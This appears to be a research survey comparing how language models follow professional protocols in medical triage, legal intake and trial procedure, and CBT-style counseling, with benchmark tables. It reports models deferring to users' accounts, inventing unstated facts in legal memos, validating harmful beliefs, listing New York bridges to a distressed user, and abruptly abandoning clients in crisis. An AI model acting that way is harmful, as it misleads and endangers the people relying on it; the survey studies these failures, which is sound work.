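The mismatch score ranks runs well. When two people compared pairs of pathways, their preferences agreed with the score 90% of the time, as often as they agreed with each other. But a mismatch of 56% has no fixed clinical meaning, because each case has only one reference pathway and a competent doctor might ask the same questions in a different order. The simulated patient may also introduce errors. When a question goes beyond the case description, the patient invents a plausible answer, which could send the model down a different branch.

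MEGA-CDP and CPGBench describe two different failures. In CPGBench, a model with no guideline leaves out advice that the situation calls for. In MEGA-CDP, a model that has the guideline and is told to follow it loses track of the steps. Adding a rule to the prompt may fix the first failure, but the second occurs when the rules are already in the prompt. The rates aren't comparable, since the studies used different models, tasks and scores. Neither study measured drift, because neither made the same request early and late in a conversation.

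A third benchmark suggests that models fail partly because they do not act on what they recognize. *Seeing Is Not Acting* (2026) describes WARD, which tests agents that follow a patient's case over time. It scores them with F1, which combines the share of correct items a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. The median score of 12 models was 48% for recognizing relevant evidence, 18% for judging the patient's condition and 12% for choosing the next actions. Most of the drop came between recognizing the evidence and judging the condition. On a triage line, a model with this problem might notice that a caller is breathless and confused but not conclude that the caller is dangerously ill.

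### When the options arrive one at a time

Callers often suggest other explanations. A father who hears that his son may have appendicitis might ask whether it could be food poisoning, then a pulled muscle, then nerves about school. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how such suggestions affect a model's answers. They took multiple-choice questions from two medical exam benchmarks, MedQA and MedMCQA, and from difficult cases published in the JAMA medical journals.

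The ordinary and conversational versions use the same questions and options. In the ordinary version, a model sees all the options at once. In the conversational version, it first chooses between the right answer and one wrong answer. Each later turn offers another wrong answer and asks the model to keep its choice or switch. The score after each turn is the share of questions on which the model has chosen the right answer at every turn so far, so a single switch to a wrong answer fails the question for good.

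Most of the 17 models were less accurate in the second version, a loss that Guo and colleagues call a *conversation tax*. Average accuracy fell from 57% to 41% on MedQA, from 59% to 42% on MedMCQA and from 53% to 39% on the JAMA cases. A model with a fixed order of preference among the options would have lost no accuracy, because the option it ranked first overall would also win each one-by-one comparison.

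The losses behind these averages vary widely by model. GPT-5.2 lost between one and three points on each benchmark, while GPT-4o, from 2024, lost 17 points on the JAMA cases. Three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, fell to about 6% on MedQA and 13% on the other two benchmarks. Those scores are close to the chances of tossing four heads in a row (6%) and three in a row (12.5%). Something about the stick-or-switch format seems to have made these models choose almost at random. They probably still had their medical knowledge, since they answered 58% to 70% of the MedQA questions correctly in the ordinary version. Without these three models, the average loss on MedQA is under 8 points instead of 16.

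Guo and colleagues also tested the models with the right answer removed from the options, so the correct response was to choose "None of the above" and keep to it. GPT-5.2 did this throughout the conversation on 70% of the MedQA questions and about 49% of the others, while the average for all models was between 20% and 25%. The researchers report steep falls from the single-message version of this test, but their table of those falls repeats the accuracy figures from the ordinary questions, so the final accuracy figures are more trustworthy than the size of the drop. They suggest that even a model that is good at defending a right diagnosis may accept a wrong one when it should reject every suggestion.

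In another test, a model that had rejected one wrong answer was then offered either the right answer or another wrong one. On the JAMA cases, GPT-5.2 accepted the right answer 93% of the time and the wrong one 20% of the time. Across all models, the averages were 71% and 48%. The study describes most of the models as tending toward "blind switching", in which they accept right and wrong suggestions equally often. That fits the three Qwen3 models, but the 23-point gap between the averages shows that, on average, the models still made some use of their medical knowledge.

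For a triage line, the lesson is more about what a caller puts forward than how long the call lasts. The tested conversations were only a few turns long and neutrally worded, whereas a worried father would push harder.

### Where the gap lies inside the model

A model that leaves out a warning may have failed to detect the danger, or detected it and not mentioned it. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) looked for this difference in the internal activations of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024. They gave it 400 patient cases, including 144 that doctors had judged to contain a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. A system prompt told the model to act as a triage assistant, say whether there was a hazard and recommend what to do.

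The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell hazardous cases from harmless ones using only the model's activations while it read them. The classifier reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 98.2%, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen hazardous case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scores would give 50%. But the model flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) in its written replies.

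Basu and colleagues subtract one figure from the other and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. But the two figures measure different things. AUROC measures how well scores rank hazardous cases above harmless ones, and it doesn't depend on the cutoff for calling a case a hazard. The 45.1% is a *sensitivity*, the share of hazards caught at one particular cutoff. Suppose four hazardous cases score 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, and two harmless ones score 0.2 and 0.1. Every hazardous case scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC is 100%. But a cutoff of 0.5 catches only two of the four hazards, so the sensitivity is 50%.

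Plain accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The classifier was right on 96% of all cases and the model's replies were right on 70%, a gap of 26 points.

Even that gap is probably too large. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "call your doctor" to decide whether it had flagged a hazard. The system prompt told the model that it was helping a care coordinator, so the model often wrote "contact the patient's healthcare provider" instead, which the program missed. With a better list of phrases, the model's measured sensitivity rose from 45.1% to 72.9%.

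The classifier's task may also have been easier than it seems. Doctors wrote 200 of the cases for the study, and the other 200 were real messages from patients. The written cases contained 132 of the 144 hazards. Labelling every written case hazardous and every real message harmless would therefore give an AUROC of 83% without using any information about symptoms. The classifier also reached 96% in the earliest layer that the researchers measured, before most of the model's processing, so it may have relied largely on the wording and style of the cases. The study shows that the activations contain information that can separate these cases, but it is weaker evidence that the model had recognised the danger and failed to report it.

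#### Attempts to correct the answers

If the information is in the model's activations, changing them might bring it into the reply. Basu and colleagues tried four methods. The first used a different model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. Adjusting the hazard concepts corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong. Adjusting random concepts corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, so choosing the relevant concepts had no benefit.

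The other three methods used Qwen. In one, the researchers trained a second network to break the activations into separate features, found 3,695 associated with hazards, and fixed the top 20 at high values. This changed no answers. In the next, they pushed the activations toward those typical of cases the model had caught. At normal strength, this corrected six answers and made six correct ones wrong. At five times that strength, it corrected 16 and made five wrong.

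A similar push at a neighboring layer, with ten times the normal strength, worked best. It corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and made four of 65 correct answers wrong. The team did not complete a comparison with a random push of that strength. They also derived the push's direction from the same cases they tested it on, which tends to make a method look better than it is. And because they used the phrase search to identify corrections, some of the 19 replies may have changed only in wording.

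Other studies of steering have had mixed results. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a targeted push produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random one. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found medical errors that a classifier could detect from a model's activations but a fixed push could not correct, and it cites similar results from several other fields. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), however, steering did reverse a model's decision about whether to use an outside tool, so the failures in triage don't prove that the gap can't be closed. Basu and colleagues suggest that a clinic could also leave the model unchanged and use the classifier as a separate alarm that sends doubtful calls to a nurse.

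### Reasoning before acting

The cleanest measurement of the gap between knowing and applying comes from outside medicine. *From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models can tell when they need an outside tool, such as a weather service or a database. For each of 1,076 tasks, the model first named the tools it would need, without using any. It then did the task freely, and the researchers recorded which tools it used. They scored both results the same way and matched them task by task, so they could count the cases in which a model judged correctly and then acted wrongly, which totals like those from CPGBench cannot show.

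On tasks that required tools, the version of Qwen3 235B that answers directly judged correctly but acted wrongly 43.9% of the time, and judged wrongly but acted correctly 1.3% of the time, a difference of 42.6 points. For the version that reasons before it answers, the figures were 4.3% and 2.4%, a difference of about 2 points. Both versions were almost equally good at naming the tools, so reasoning nearly closed the gap by making the model act on a judgment it could already make.

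It did not do so everywhere. DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons first, judged correctly but acted wrongly on 45% of the same tasks. On tasks that needed no tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it needed none but used one anyway 23% of the time without reasoning and 42% of the time with it. So reasoning may help a model take the steps a task requires without helping it avoid unnecessary ones. A triage protocol requires both, since the model has to ask about danger signs and refrain from naming a dose.

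The medical evidence on required steps is less encouraging. Chen and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, each with and without reasoning. When the models had to question the patient, the reasoning versions reached the right conclusion more often (23% against 17% for the smaller model, and 26% against 22% for the larger). But they strayed further from the guideline's pathway, with mismatches of 73% against 62% for the smaller model and 69% against 58% for the larger. They also finished only about four in five conversations in the required format, while the versions without reasoning finished nearly all of them. The unfinished conversations probably account for some of the extra mismatch.

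## Law: interviewing a client and testing the client's account

A client who tells a lawyer that a contract is invalid is mixing an account of events with a legal conclusion that may be wrong. Lawyers use the first interview, called *intake*, to separate the two.

An intake protocol requires the lawyer to ask systematically about dates, documents, payments and people instead of waiting for the client to mention them. The lawyer treats the story as what the client believes and looks for evidence on both sides. The analysis has to stay within the governing law, and the lawyer records anything the client can't answer as unknown.

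Clients leave out many relevant details. In *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 students had two minutes to read the facts of a real Chinese civil case, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. The eight law students included 86.6% of the details that mattered to the dispute, while the other eight students included 68.1% in messages almost as long.

### A client with a court record behind the story

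*DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models as the lawyer in such an interview. Its 461 cases, 264 under Chinese law and 197 under US law, are built from published court opinions. For each case, legal experts wrote one version of the facts as the client believes them, in everyday language, and another as the court found them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 plays the simulated client and answers from the first version, while only the LLM judges see the second.

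In one Chinese case, a factory worker accepted a settlement of 4,000 yuan on the day of leaving hospital. The client believes that the factory applied pressure and that the agreement is therefore invalid. The appeal court rejected that legal basis but canceled the agreement as grossly unfair. The worker had signed before anyone assessed the disability, and without knowing that the factory had applied the day before to have the injury recognized as work-related. A lawyer has to ask for the dates and payment records to reach that analysis, and then tell the client that the claim needs a different legal basis.

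The lawyer model starts with only the client's opening statement and the name of the governing legal system. It can send the client up to ten messages before it submits a memo, a written analysis of the case. Its prompt tells it to interview systematically, to treat the client's account as belief, not established fact, and to apply the right country's law. The test therefore measures whether the model follows instructions it was given, unlike CPGBench, where the models weren't shown the guidelines. But the prompt also tells the model to write the best memo possible even if information is incomplete, which might encourage it to fill in missing facts, and no rule tells it to mark unknowns as unknown.

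Three LLM judges score each session, except that no judge scores a lawyer model from its own company. The table gives results for seven of the 26 models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Required inquiries made | Facts covered in the memo | Facts treated correctly | Legal issues addressed | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.576 | 0.837 | 0.583 | 0.541 | 0.934 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.563 | 0.787 | 0.530 | 0.467 | 0.936 |
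| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.399 | 0.732 | 0.518 | 0.425 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.355 | 0.730 | 0.531 | 0.348 | 0.873 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.360 | 0.766 | 0.504 | 0.331 | 0.884 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.386 | 0.805 | 0.441 | 0.257 | 0.741 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.095 | 0.202 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.268 |

The overall score for legal reasoning is the average of the columns for facts treated correctly and legal issues addressed. GPT-5.5 has the highest score, 0.562. It was released in April 2026, so the best models of December 2026 are newer. Compared with GPT-5.2, released about four months earlier, it scores six points higher on legal reasoning but only one point higher on asking the required questions.

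The inquiry scores probably understate how well the models interview. The required inquiries in one US case include subpoenaing phone records and questioning police officers under oath, but the model can only talk to the client. Items like these may partly explain why GPT-5.5 scored lower on inquiries in the US cases (0.518) than in the Chinese ones (0.635). The simulated client also keeps each reply to two or three short sentences, even though one inheritance case has 15 required inquiries, most with several parts. The leaderboard includes no human lawyers, so it is hard to say how close to 1 a good interviewer could get.

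### Most of the facts and the wrong case

A fact counts as treated correctly only if the memo covers it and treats it in line with the court record. GPT-5.5 correctly treated roughly 70% of the facts it covered, and Grok 4.1 Fast about 55%.

The two scores can differ widely. In one dispute over performance pay, the client claimed that a bonus was too small because the employer had treated the client as an accountant instead of a deputy finance manager. Claude Opus 4.6 made 75% of the required inquiries and covered 95% of the facts, and the judges found support for every claim in its memo. But it scored 0.100 for treating the facts correctly and 0 for addressing the legal issues.

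The case depended on whether the client had any right to the bonus. A lawyer needed to find out whether a contract or policy promised it, whether the job title determined the amount, and whether a figure on the pay slip was a commitment or just an accounting entry. The client had also moved to an affiliated company that might count as a separate employer. Claude asked about many of these points, but then wrote the memo as if the employer owed the money. It treated the pay-slip figure as strong evidence of a debt and gave a lot of space to time limits and preserving evidence, even though a claim brought in time would still fail if nobody had promised the bonus.

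The high scores are less surprising because a model can do very well on both measures by accurately repeating the client's story. The judges count a fact as covered if the memo discusses the topic in either the client's version or the court's, and they count a claim as supported if the client said it.

Other ways of scoring an interview could miss the problem. *Multi-Agent Simulator Drives Language Models for Legal Intensive Interaction* (2025), an earlier study of simulated interviews between lawyers and plaintiffs, uses an LLM judge to rate whether the lawyer leads the conversation, shows professional knowledge and reasons clearly. Claude's interview might have scored well on all three criteria, because none of them covers whether the lawyer tested the client's story.

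### Deference to the client's version

Zhang, Shi and colleagues call this failure *legal sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth. In a legal memo it is harder to spot than plain agreement, because the model uses real legal knowledge to argue from a premise it never checked. The researchers look for it where a model covers many facts but handles few of them correctly.

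That pattern can have other causes. The model may not know the law, or it may take a defensible view that the final court rejected. In the factory case, the first court had treated the settlement as voluntary. In a US case about police who failed to enforce a restraining order, a federal appeals court accepted the client's constitutional argument before the Supreme Court rejected it.

The experts also chose as the client a party whose position the court had at least partly rejected, and about 69% of the facts in a typical case are disputed. The test therefore has more chances to detect a lawyer who believes too much than one who doubts a client who is right. Ten legal experts checked a sample of the LLM judges' verdicts and agreed with 95.5% of them. The sample covered inquiries and legal issues but not the fact scores, which are the main evidence for sycophancy.

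The lawyer role may encourage a model to defer to the client. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) notes that attorneys are expected to take a side, and argues that a model in that role may select facts strategically instead of merely flattering the user. Partiality is proper in court, but during intake it hurts the client, who needs to hear about the weak points before paying for a lawsuit. Repeating the same interviews with a model told to act as a neutral assessor would show how much of the deference comes from the lawyer role.

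### Quiet clients and combative ones

The researchers ran every case with four kinds of client, all with the same beliefs about the facts. The *cooperative* client is organized and forthcoming. The *dependent* client is anxious, rambles, and asks the lawyer what to do. The *withdrawn* client distrusts outsiders, gives minimal answers, and dodges sensitive questions. The *adversarial* client is blunt, pushes a point of view, and resents being questioned.

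Dependent and withdrawn clients lowered the models' scores most. Scores with adversarial clients stayed much closer to those with cooperative ones, probably because a client who argues also reveals information. A hypothetical client who says "I know what I signed, and nobody told me about any assessment" is rude but gives the lawyer something to check. A withdrawn client gives the lawyer very little information, and a dependent one leaves the lawyer to decide what matters.

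The losses were largest in gathering information and in the legal reasoning that depends on it. In one case, a withdrawn client complained about an online post that accused the family of child abuse. The client avoided saying whether the post had masked the child's face, whether it gave identifying details, or what the authorities had found. Kimi K2.6 made only 29% of the required inquiries and stopped with two of its ten turns unused. It then wrote in its memo that the post showed the child's face and real name and that the accusation was false. It scored 0 for treating the facts correctly and 0 for addressing the legal issues. The prompt had told the model to watch for omissions but did not state the professional duty to mark them as unknown.

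Missing information, which the model fills in to suit the client, seems to explain these results better than persuasion does. Outside law, *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 factual questions and found that they gave way more when a user stated an opinion confidently, while social pressure mattered little. If clients did their damage by persuading the model, the hesitant, dependent client should do less than the adversarial one, but the dependent client did more.

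Some of the drop comes from the test itself, because the simulator's instructions make the withdrawn client evade direct questions. Even a skilled lawyer would learn less from this client in ten messages. The test has no human lawyers for comparison, so it can't show how much of the drop is due to the difficulty of the client and how much to the weakness of the model.

### Ignoring the instruction or lacking the skill

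A model that accepts the client's theory breaks the rule in its prompt to treat the account as the client's belief. The rule is simple but hard to follow. To question the pay slip, Claude had to recognize that a figure on it might not be a promise.

The differences between areas of law suggest that skill and legal knowledge matter a lot. GPT-5.5 had the same instructions in every US case and gathered information about equally well in tort cases (0.610) and privacy cases (0.565), but its legal reasoning score was 0.720 in torts and 0.231 in privacy. Ignoring the prompt would not obviously produce this gap, though the privacy cases may also have stricter scoring criteria.

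*LexPilot* uses newer models and separates the decision to ask from the ability to ask well. Zhang, Li and colleagues turned 432 Chinese judgments into pairs of consultations, one complete and one missing essential details. The prompt told the model to predict the verdict if it had enough information and to ask questions if it did not. The researchers measured how well each model told complete consultations from incomplete ones using macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two kinds. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 0.721.

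A revised prompt then required the model to ask questions. It had two rounds to produce at least one that was relevant to the dispute and that the client could answer. Claude Opus 5 managed this in 74% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 73%. Both are among the strongest models, and their failures even when required to ask point to a lack of skill.

Models also tend not to ask for missing information. In a preliminary test, three models told the user in only 4% to 7% of replies that essential details were missing, and went straight to a verdict in 34% to 41%. Asking questions generally improved the models' later predictions, but those predictions were still about 24% worse, in relative terms, than predictions from complete consultations.

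*DLawBench* could separate the explanations by running the same cases under three more conditions. The first would remove the rule about testing the client's account from the prompt. If the scores stayed the same, the rule was having no effect. The second would list the inquiries each case requires. If a model then asked the questions it had missed, it had lacked the skill to think of them. If it still skipped them, it was failing to follow instructions. The third would give the model all the facts and have it write the memo without an interview, which would expose weaknesses in its legal analysis. A separate test could ask the model, in a copy of the conversation, which of the client's claims remain unproven. If it can list them but relies on them in the memo anyway, it has a gap between knowing and applying like those found in medicine.

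### Presiding over a trial

A court hearing has a more explicit protocol than an interview. *Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2025) put the steps of Chinese civil and criminal trials into a model's prompt and had it preside as the judge, while other models played the parties, lawyers and prosecutor. A civil trial has five stages and a criminal trial has three. The model completes a stage only if it takes every required action, such as confirming the parties' identities, explaining their rights and asking whether they object to any of the court's personnel.

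The study tested 17 models, all now old. The GPT-4o version dates from November 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. The table shows the results for six models as percentages.

| Model | Civil stages completed | Quality of civil judgment | Criminal stages completed | Correct criminal charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.8 | 28.5 | 46.4 | 60.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.3 | 21.2 | 47.8 | 88.4 |
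| Gemma 3 27B | 68.5 | 15.5 | 52.9 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.8 | 12.8 | 44.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 49.7 | 17.0 | 25.4 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

(For some models, notably DeepSeek-V3, the paper's combined procedure score doesn't match its own breakdown, so the table uses the breakdown.)

Jia and colleagues conclude that following the procedure is necessary for a precise judgment, but their criminal trials don't support this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the correct charge in 88% of cases while completing fewer than half of the stages. It received the established facts before the trial, and the prosecutor's role was to present the charge, so it could name the crime without conducting a proper hearing. These trials resemble false passes. In the civil trials, by contrast, GPT-4o completed most of the procedure but reached poor judgments.

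The models had particular trouble with the preliminary stages, rather than starting well and declining later. But the opening of a civil trial has eight required actions, while no later stage has more than four. By the same arithmetic as for the ten-step protocol, a model that takes each action 95% of the time completes a stage of eight actions 66% of the time and a stage of four 81% of the time. The opening could therefore look weakest even if the models were equally reliable at every action.

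Most failed trials ended without a judgment. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, averaged 1.2 turns per civil trial, compared with about 38 for GPT-4o. A model fails under the scoring rules if it runs through the whole trial in a single message, without letting anyone else speak.

### Models trained for legal work

LegalOne-8B, a model specialized in Chinese law, came last in *DLawBench*, with a legal reasoning score of 0.076. It did much better in *LexPilot*, where it scored 0.677 at telling complete consultations from incomplete ones, higher than all five open general models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When it had to ask a question, it found a useful one 62% of the time, about the same as the weakest of those five.

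Part of the difference may come from the format. In *DLawBench*, the lawyer has to write every message as structured code, and a session without a valid memo scores zero. If LegalOne-8B submitted a valid memo in 43% of its sessions (an illustrative figure), its average of 0.268 for supported claims would mean about 0.62 in those sessions, the same as the two general models just above it. Its coverage of facts in those sessions would be about 0.47, also close to theirs. Those two models have 32 billion parameters, four times as many, so LegalOne-8B's last place is weak evidence about whether legal training helps or hurts.

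*Ready Jurist One* compares Chatlaw2, a legal model with 7 billion parameters, with Qwen3 4B, a smaller general model. Chatlaw2 answered yes-or-no legal questions almost as well as Qwen3 (60.6% correct against 62.2%) but could barely carry out a legal task. On the measures of process, which include document format, legal reasoning and court procedure, Chatlaw2 averaged 3.0% and Qwen3 averaged 26.4%. Chatlaw2 is also the older model, so its legal training may not be the cause.

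### What the legal tests leave open about length

*DLawBench* gives one set of scores per session, after at most ten messages to the client. These scores can't show whether the lawyer model gets worse over a long conversation, or even whether it asked better questions at the second turn than at the ninth. Zhang, Shi and colleagues list turn-by-turn scoring as future work. The civil trials in *Ready Jurist One* are longer, but each stage requires different actions, so a difference between early and late stages could be due to length or difficulty. Neither study makes the same request early and late in a conversation. Whether a lawyer model becomes more deferential as an interview goes on is still unknown.

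*LegalWorld* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) simulates a much longer legal process, following a Chinese civil dispute from the first consultation through drafting and trial to the appeal, with about 500,000 tokens per case. Evaluators with legal backgrounds rated how well each stage followed procedure, and the average was 8.91 out of 10 for the first consultation and 8.99 for the appeal hearing. These scores also leave open whether adherence declines as a single transcript grows, because each stage has its own dialogue, and the clients and lawyers carry forward a structured record of the facts, evidence and claims.

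## Counseling: therapy methods and professional ethics

A lawyer can plan much of a first interview as a list of questions. A therapy method leaves more to judgment, because the right thing to say next depends on what the client has just said and how they are reacting.

### What two methods ask of each reply

*Cognitive behavioral therapy* (CBT) treats thoughts, feelings and behavior as affecting one another, so a client may feel better after examining a thought that turns out to be inaccurate. For example, a client might say, "My boss ignored my email, so she's about to fire me." The counselor first establishes what happened, then asks what the client thought, felt and did, and only then helps the client test the thought, perhaps by asking what else could explain the silence. A counselor who immediately replies "She's probably just busy" might be right, but has skipped most of these steps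 and given the client an explanation instead of helping the client find one.

*Motivational interviewing* helps people change habits such as drinking. The therapist draws out the client's own reasons for change with open questions and *reflections*, statements that restate what the client has expressed. If a client says "I should cut down, but a drink is the only way I relax", a simple reflection might be "Drinking relaxes you." A complex reflection adds something the client has not quite said, such as "You want to stop, and you're afraid of losing your one break in the day." The therapist avoids confronting or persuading the client.

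Trained raters score whole sessions, and for CBT they often use the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) describes this scale as the most common measure of competence in CBT. It has 11 items, such as setting an agenda, pacing, and helping clients reach their own conclusions. Raters score each item from 0 to 6, and a total of 40 out of 66 counts as good.

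Raters score motivational interviewing with a coding system called MITI. They give overall marks from 1 to 5 for technique and for the relationship with the client, and count particular kinds of statement. According to Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, a good session has overall marks of at least 4 and two reflections for every question, and at least half of the reflections are complex.

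### How closely human therapists follow their methods

Even experts don't score sessions identically. In *Relationships between clinician-level attributes and fidelity-consistent and fidelity-inconsistent modifications*, raters trained on standard recordings and met monthly to compare their scores. On 15 sessions all of them rated, their intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect) was 0.61. They agreed 93% of the time on whether a session had earned a score of at least 40.

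Therapists depart from their methods often enough that researchers have a name for it, *therapist drift*. *Clinicians' Experiences of Delivering Cognitive Behaviour Therapy Ten (CBT‐T)* found that some clinicians did not always follow the protocol for a form of CBT. It cites earlier work that links drift to factors including therapists' anxiety, knowledge and theoretical leanings. *A quantitative process evaluation of a feasibility randomised controlled trial* reports that, in one trial of CBT for people with diabetes and disordered eating, raters placed some sessions at "advanced beginner" and another at "expert". Jha and colleagues cite a review in which therapists struggled to reach even beginner proficiency in motivational interviewing after training.

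Close supervision may improve clinicians' scores. In *Effect of Computer-Assisted Cognitive Behavior Therapy vs Usual Care on Depression*, a clinician whose supervisor listened to recordings about twice a month passed all 40 rated sessions, with scores between 43 and 62. A model can therefore look good or bad depending on whether it is compared with this clinician, an average therapist or a volunteer with a few weeks' training.

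### Fifteen ethical risks under a CBT prompt

*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of language models prompted to act as counselors. It compared the models' behavior with professional ethical standards instead of using a rating scale. The study followed seven peer counselors, laypeople with CBT training who support others on an online platform. Between May 2023 and October 2024, the counselors wrote CBT prompts for versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. They tested the prompts in 110 sessions, playing the client and talking about their own real problems, and met weekly to discuss how the models had behaved.

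Three licensed clinical psychologists reviewed another 27 sessions, bringing the total to 137. In these 27, a model with a CBT prompt answered messages that real clients had written to human peer counselors. From the counselors' discussions and the psychologists' reviews, the researchers identified 15 risks and matched them to professional codes such as the American Psychological Association's.

| Group | Risks |
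|---|---|
| Adapting to the client | Applying the method rigidly; dismissing the client's experience |
| Working with the client | Dominating the conversation; imposing solutions; validating unhealthy beliefs; wrongly blaming clients for their own distress |
| Deceptive empathy | Phrases such as "I understand"; posing as a companion |
| Unfair discrimination | Gender, cultural and religious bias |
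| Safety and crises | Greater danger to users who can't spot mistakes; poor handling of crises; failing to recognize its own limits and refer clients elsewhere; abandoning the client |

In one session, a client said she felt that her father wished she had never been born and that she was a burden. The model called this a heavy burden to bear. All three psychologists objected that it had reinforced the belief instead of helping her examine it. In another session, a client wrote about feeling lonely and depressed. The model replied that it was unable to help and suggested talking to someone else, but gave no crisis line. One psychologist pointed out that the client had been describing rejection and that the model's reply was another rejection.

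The first risk in the table comes from following a protocol too closely. The models classified quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking", a standard CBT label, and kept to the textbook steps whether or not they suited the client. The psychologists counted this as a fault. The triage line's rule is meant to ensure that every caller is asked about danger signs, but in therapy a model can take each step in order and still fail, because the method also requires it to judge which thought matters and whether the client is ready to question it.

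Iftikhar and colleagues aimed to identify kinds of failure and do not report how often each occurred. The counselors were still revising their prompts during the 110 sessions, so some of the failures may belong to early drafts. The study analyzed the counselors' discussions of those sessions, not the transcripts. Some of the listed failures are also weak evidence about whether a model follows instructions. One is that users have difficulty spotting bad advice, which concerns the users and not the model. Another is gender bias, where the evidence came from a counselor whose messages drew warnings when the perpetrator was a woman but not when it was a man. Those warnings might have come from the platform's filter and not from the model.

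#### The same clients with human counselors

The 2025 paper has no human control group, but *Therapy as an NLP Task*, which appeared in its final form in October 2026, compares the 27 model sessions with the 27 original human ones. The psychologists reviewed both sets without being told which was which. The model was GPT-4, with the prompt the peer counselors had settled on after 18 months.

The human counselors strayed from the CBT method. They failed to set an agenda, chatted about unrelated things, and tried to deal with too many thoughts at once. One took a break to feed a neighbor's dog. GPT-4 kept to the CBT structure, but it lectured, hurried through the steps, and treated everything a client mentioned as equally important. When one client mentioned panic attacks and a child, the human counselor, unlike GPT-4, asked whether the client had recently become a father, and used the answer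 to understand what his family and culture expected of a new father.

The human counselors and GPT-4 also both made dangerous mistakes. The counselors carried on with clients in crisis whom they were not qualified to help, and one presented self-harm as a normal response to stress. GPT-4 tended to end such conversations abruptly. Both validated harmful beliefs, but GPT-4 did this much more often. Iftikhar and colleagues conclude that the model's sessions were less effective overall. They had the psychologists fill in the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale but did not report the scores, because the clients' words came from conversations with someone else. The conclusion therefore rests on three psychologists' written judgments of an old model. In Brown University's *New study* (2025), an announcement of the ethics research, Iftikhar acknowledges that human therapists run the same risks but stresses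 that a licensing board can hold a therapist to account.

### Guidelines in the prompt and clients at risk

*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reports failure rates for models given professional standards in their prompt. The researchers reviewed ten therapy manuals and practice guides used in the United States and Britain and summarized them in a system prompt, which included instructions not to go along with delusions or enable suicidal thinking. They then tested GPT-4o and four Llama models with ten messages, two for each of five symptoms. In one, the user says "I just lost my job" and asks about tall bridges in New York, and a reply fails if it names any.

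The guidelines greatly improved the replies, but GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models still responded appropriately less than 80% of the time overall, compared with 93% for sixteen human therapists. The models responded appropriately to mania almost every time and to suicidal thinking about 80% of the time. For delusions, GPT-4o and the largest Llama model did so only about 45% of the time. In reply to one version of the bridge question, GPT-4o recognized the distress, expressed sympathy and recommended a mental health professional, but then listed bridges anyway.

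The figure for delusions is based on only two messages, so consistently failing one would hold a model's score near half. One message comes from a client who believes they are dead, and a reply passes only if it tells the client that they are probably alive. All the models failed this message, although they all invited the client to say more. The pass mark does not distinguish that invitation from agreeing with the delusion.

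Moore and colleagues also asked models survey questions about fictional people with mental illnesses, such as whether the model would work closely with them. Even with the guidelines in the prompt, GPT-4o gave a stigmatizing answer 38% of the time and the largest Llama model 75%. As the researchers note, a model's survey answers may have little to do with how it treats a client, so the replies to clients are the stronger evidence.

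### The pull toward validating the client

Validation, or accepting how a client feels, is part of good therapy, but it becomes a problem when a model offers it regardless of what the client needs. One might expect this from the default assistant, given its agreeable manner. Sinha, Guttal and colleagues (2026), in *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?*, looked for this pattern in small open models. The models showed good knowledge of CBT, scoring between 75% and 96% on questions from licensing exams. DeepSeek-R1-8B had the best exam score, but in a preliminary study, experts rated its replies to clients the least effective and classed two-thirds of them as validation.

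The main study used three other models, with 14 simulated clients and ten turns each. At every turn, a prompt had the model write three candidate replies. One validated the client's feelings, one asked a question to help the client examine the belief, and one offered another way of seeing the situation. The model then scored its candidates and sent the one with the highest score. The table shows how often each kind was sent, out of 140 turns.

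| Model | Validation | Questioning the belief | Another perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 115 | 25 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 90 | 36 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 30 | 109 | 1 |

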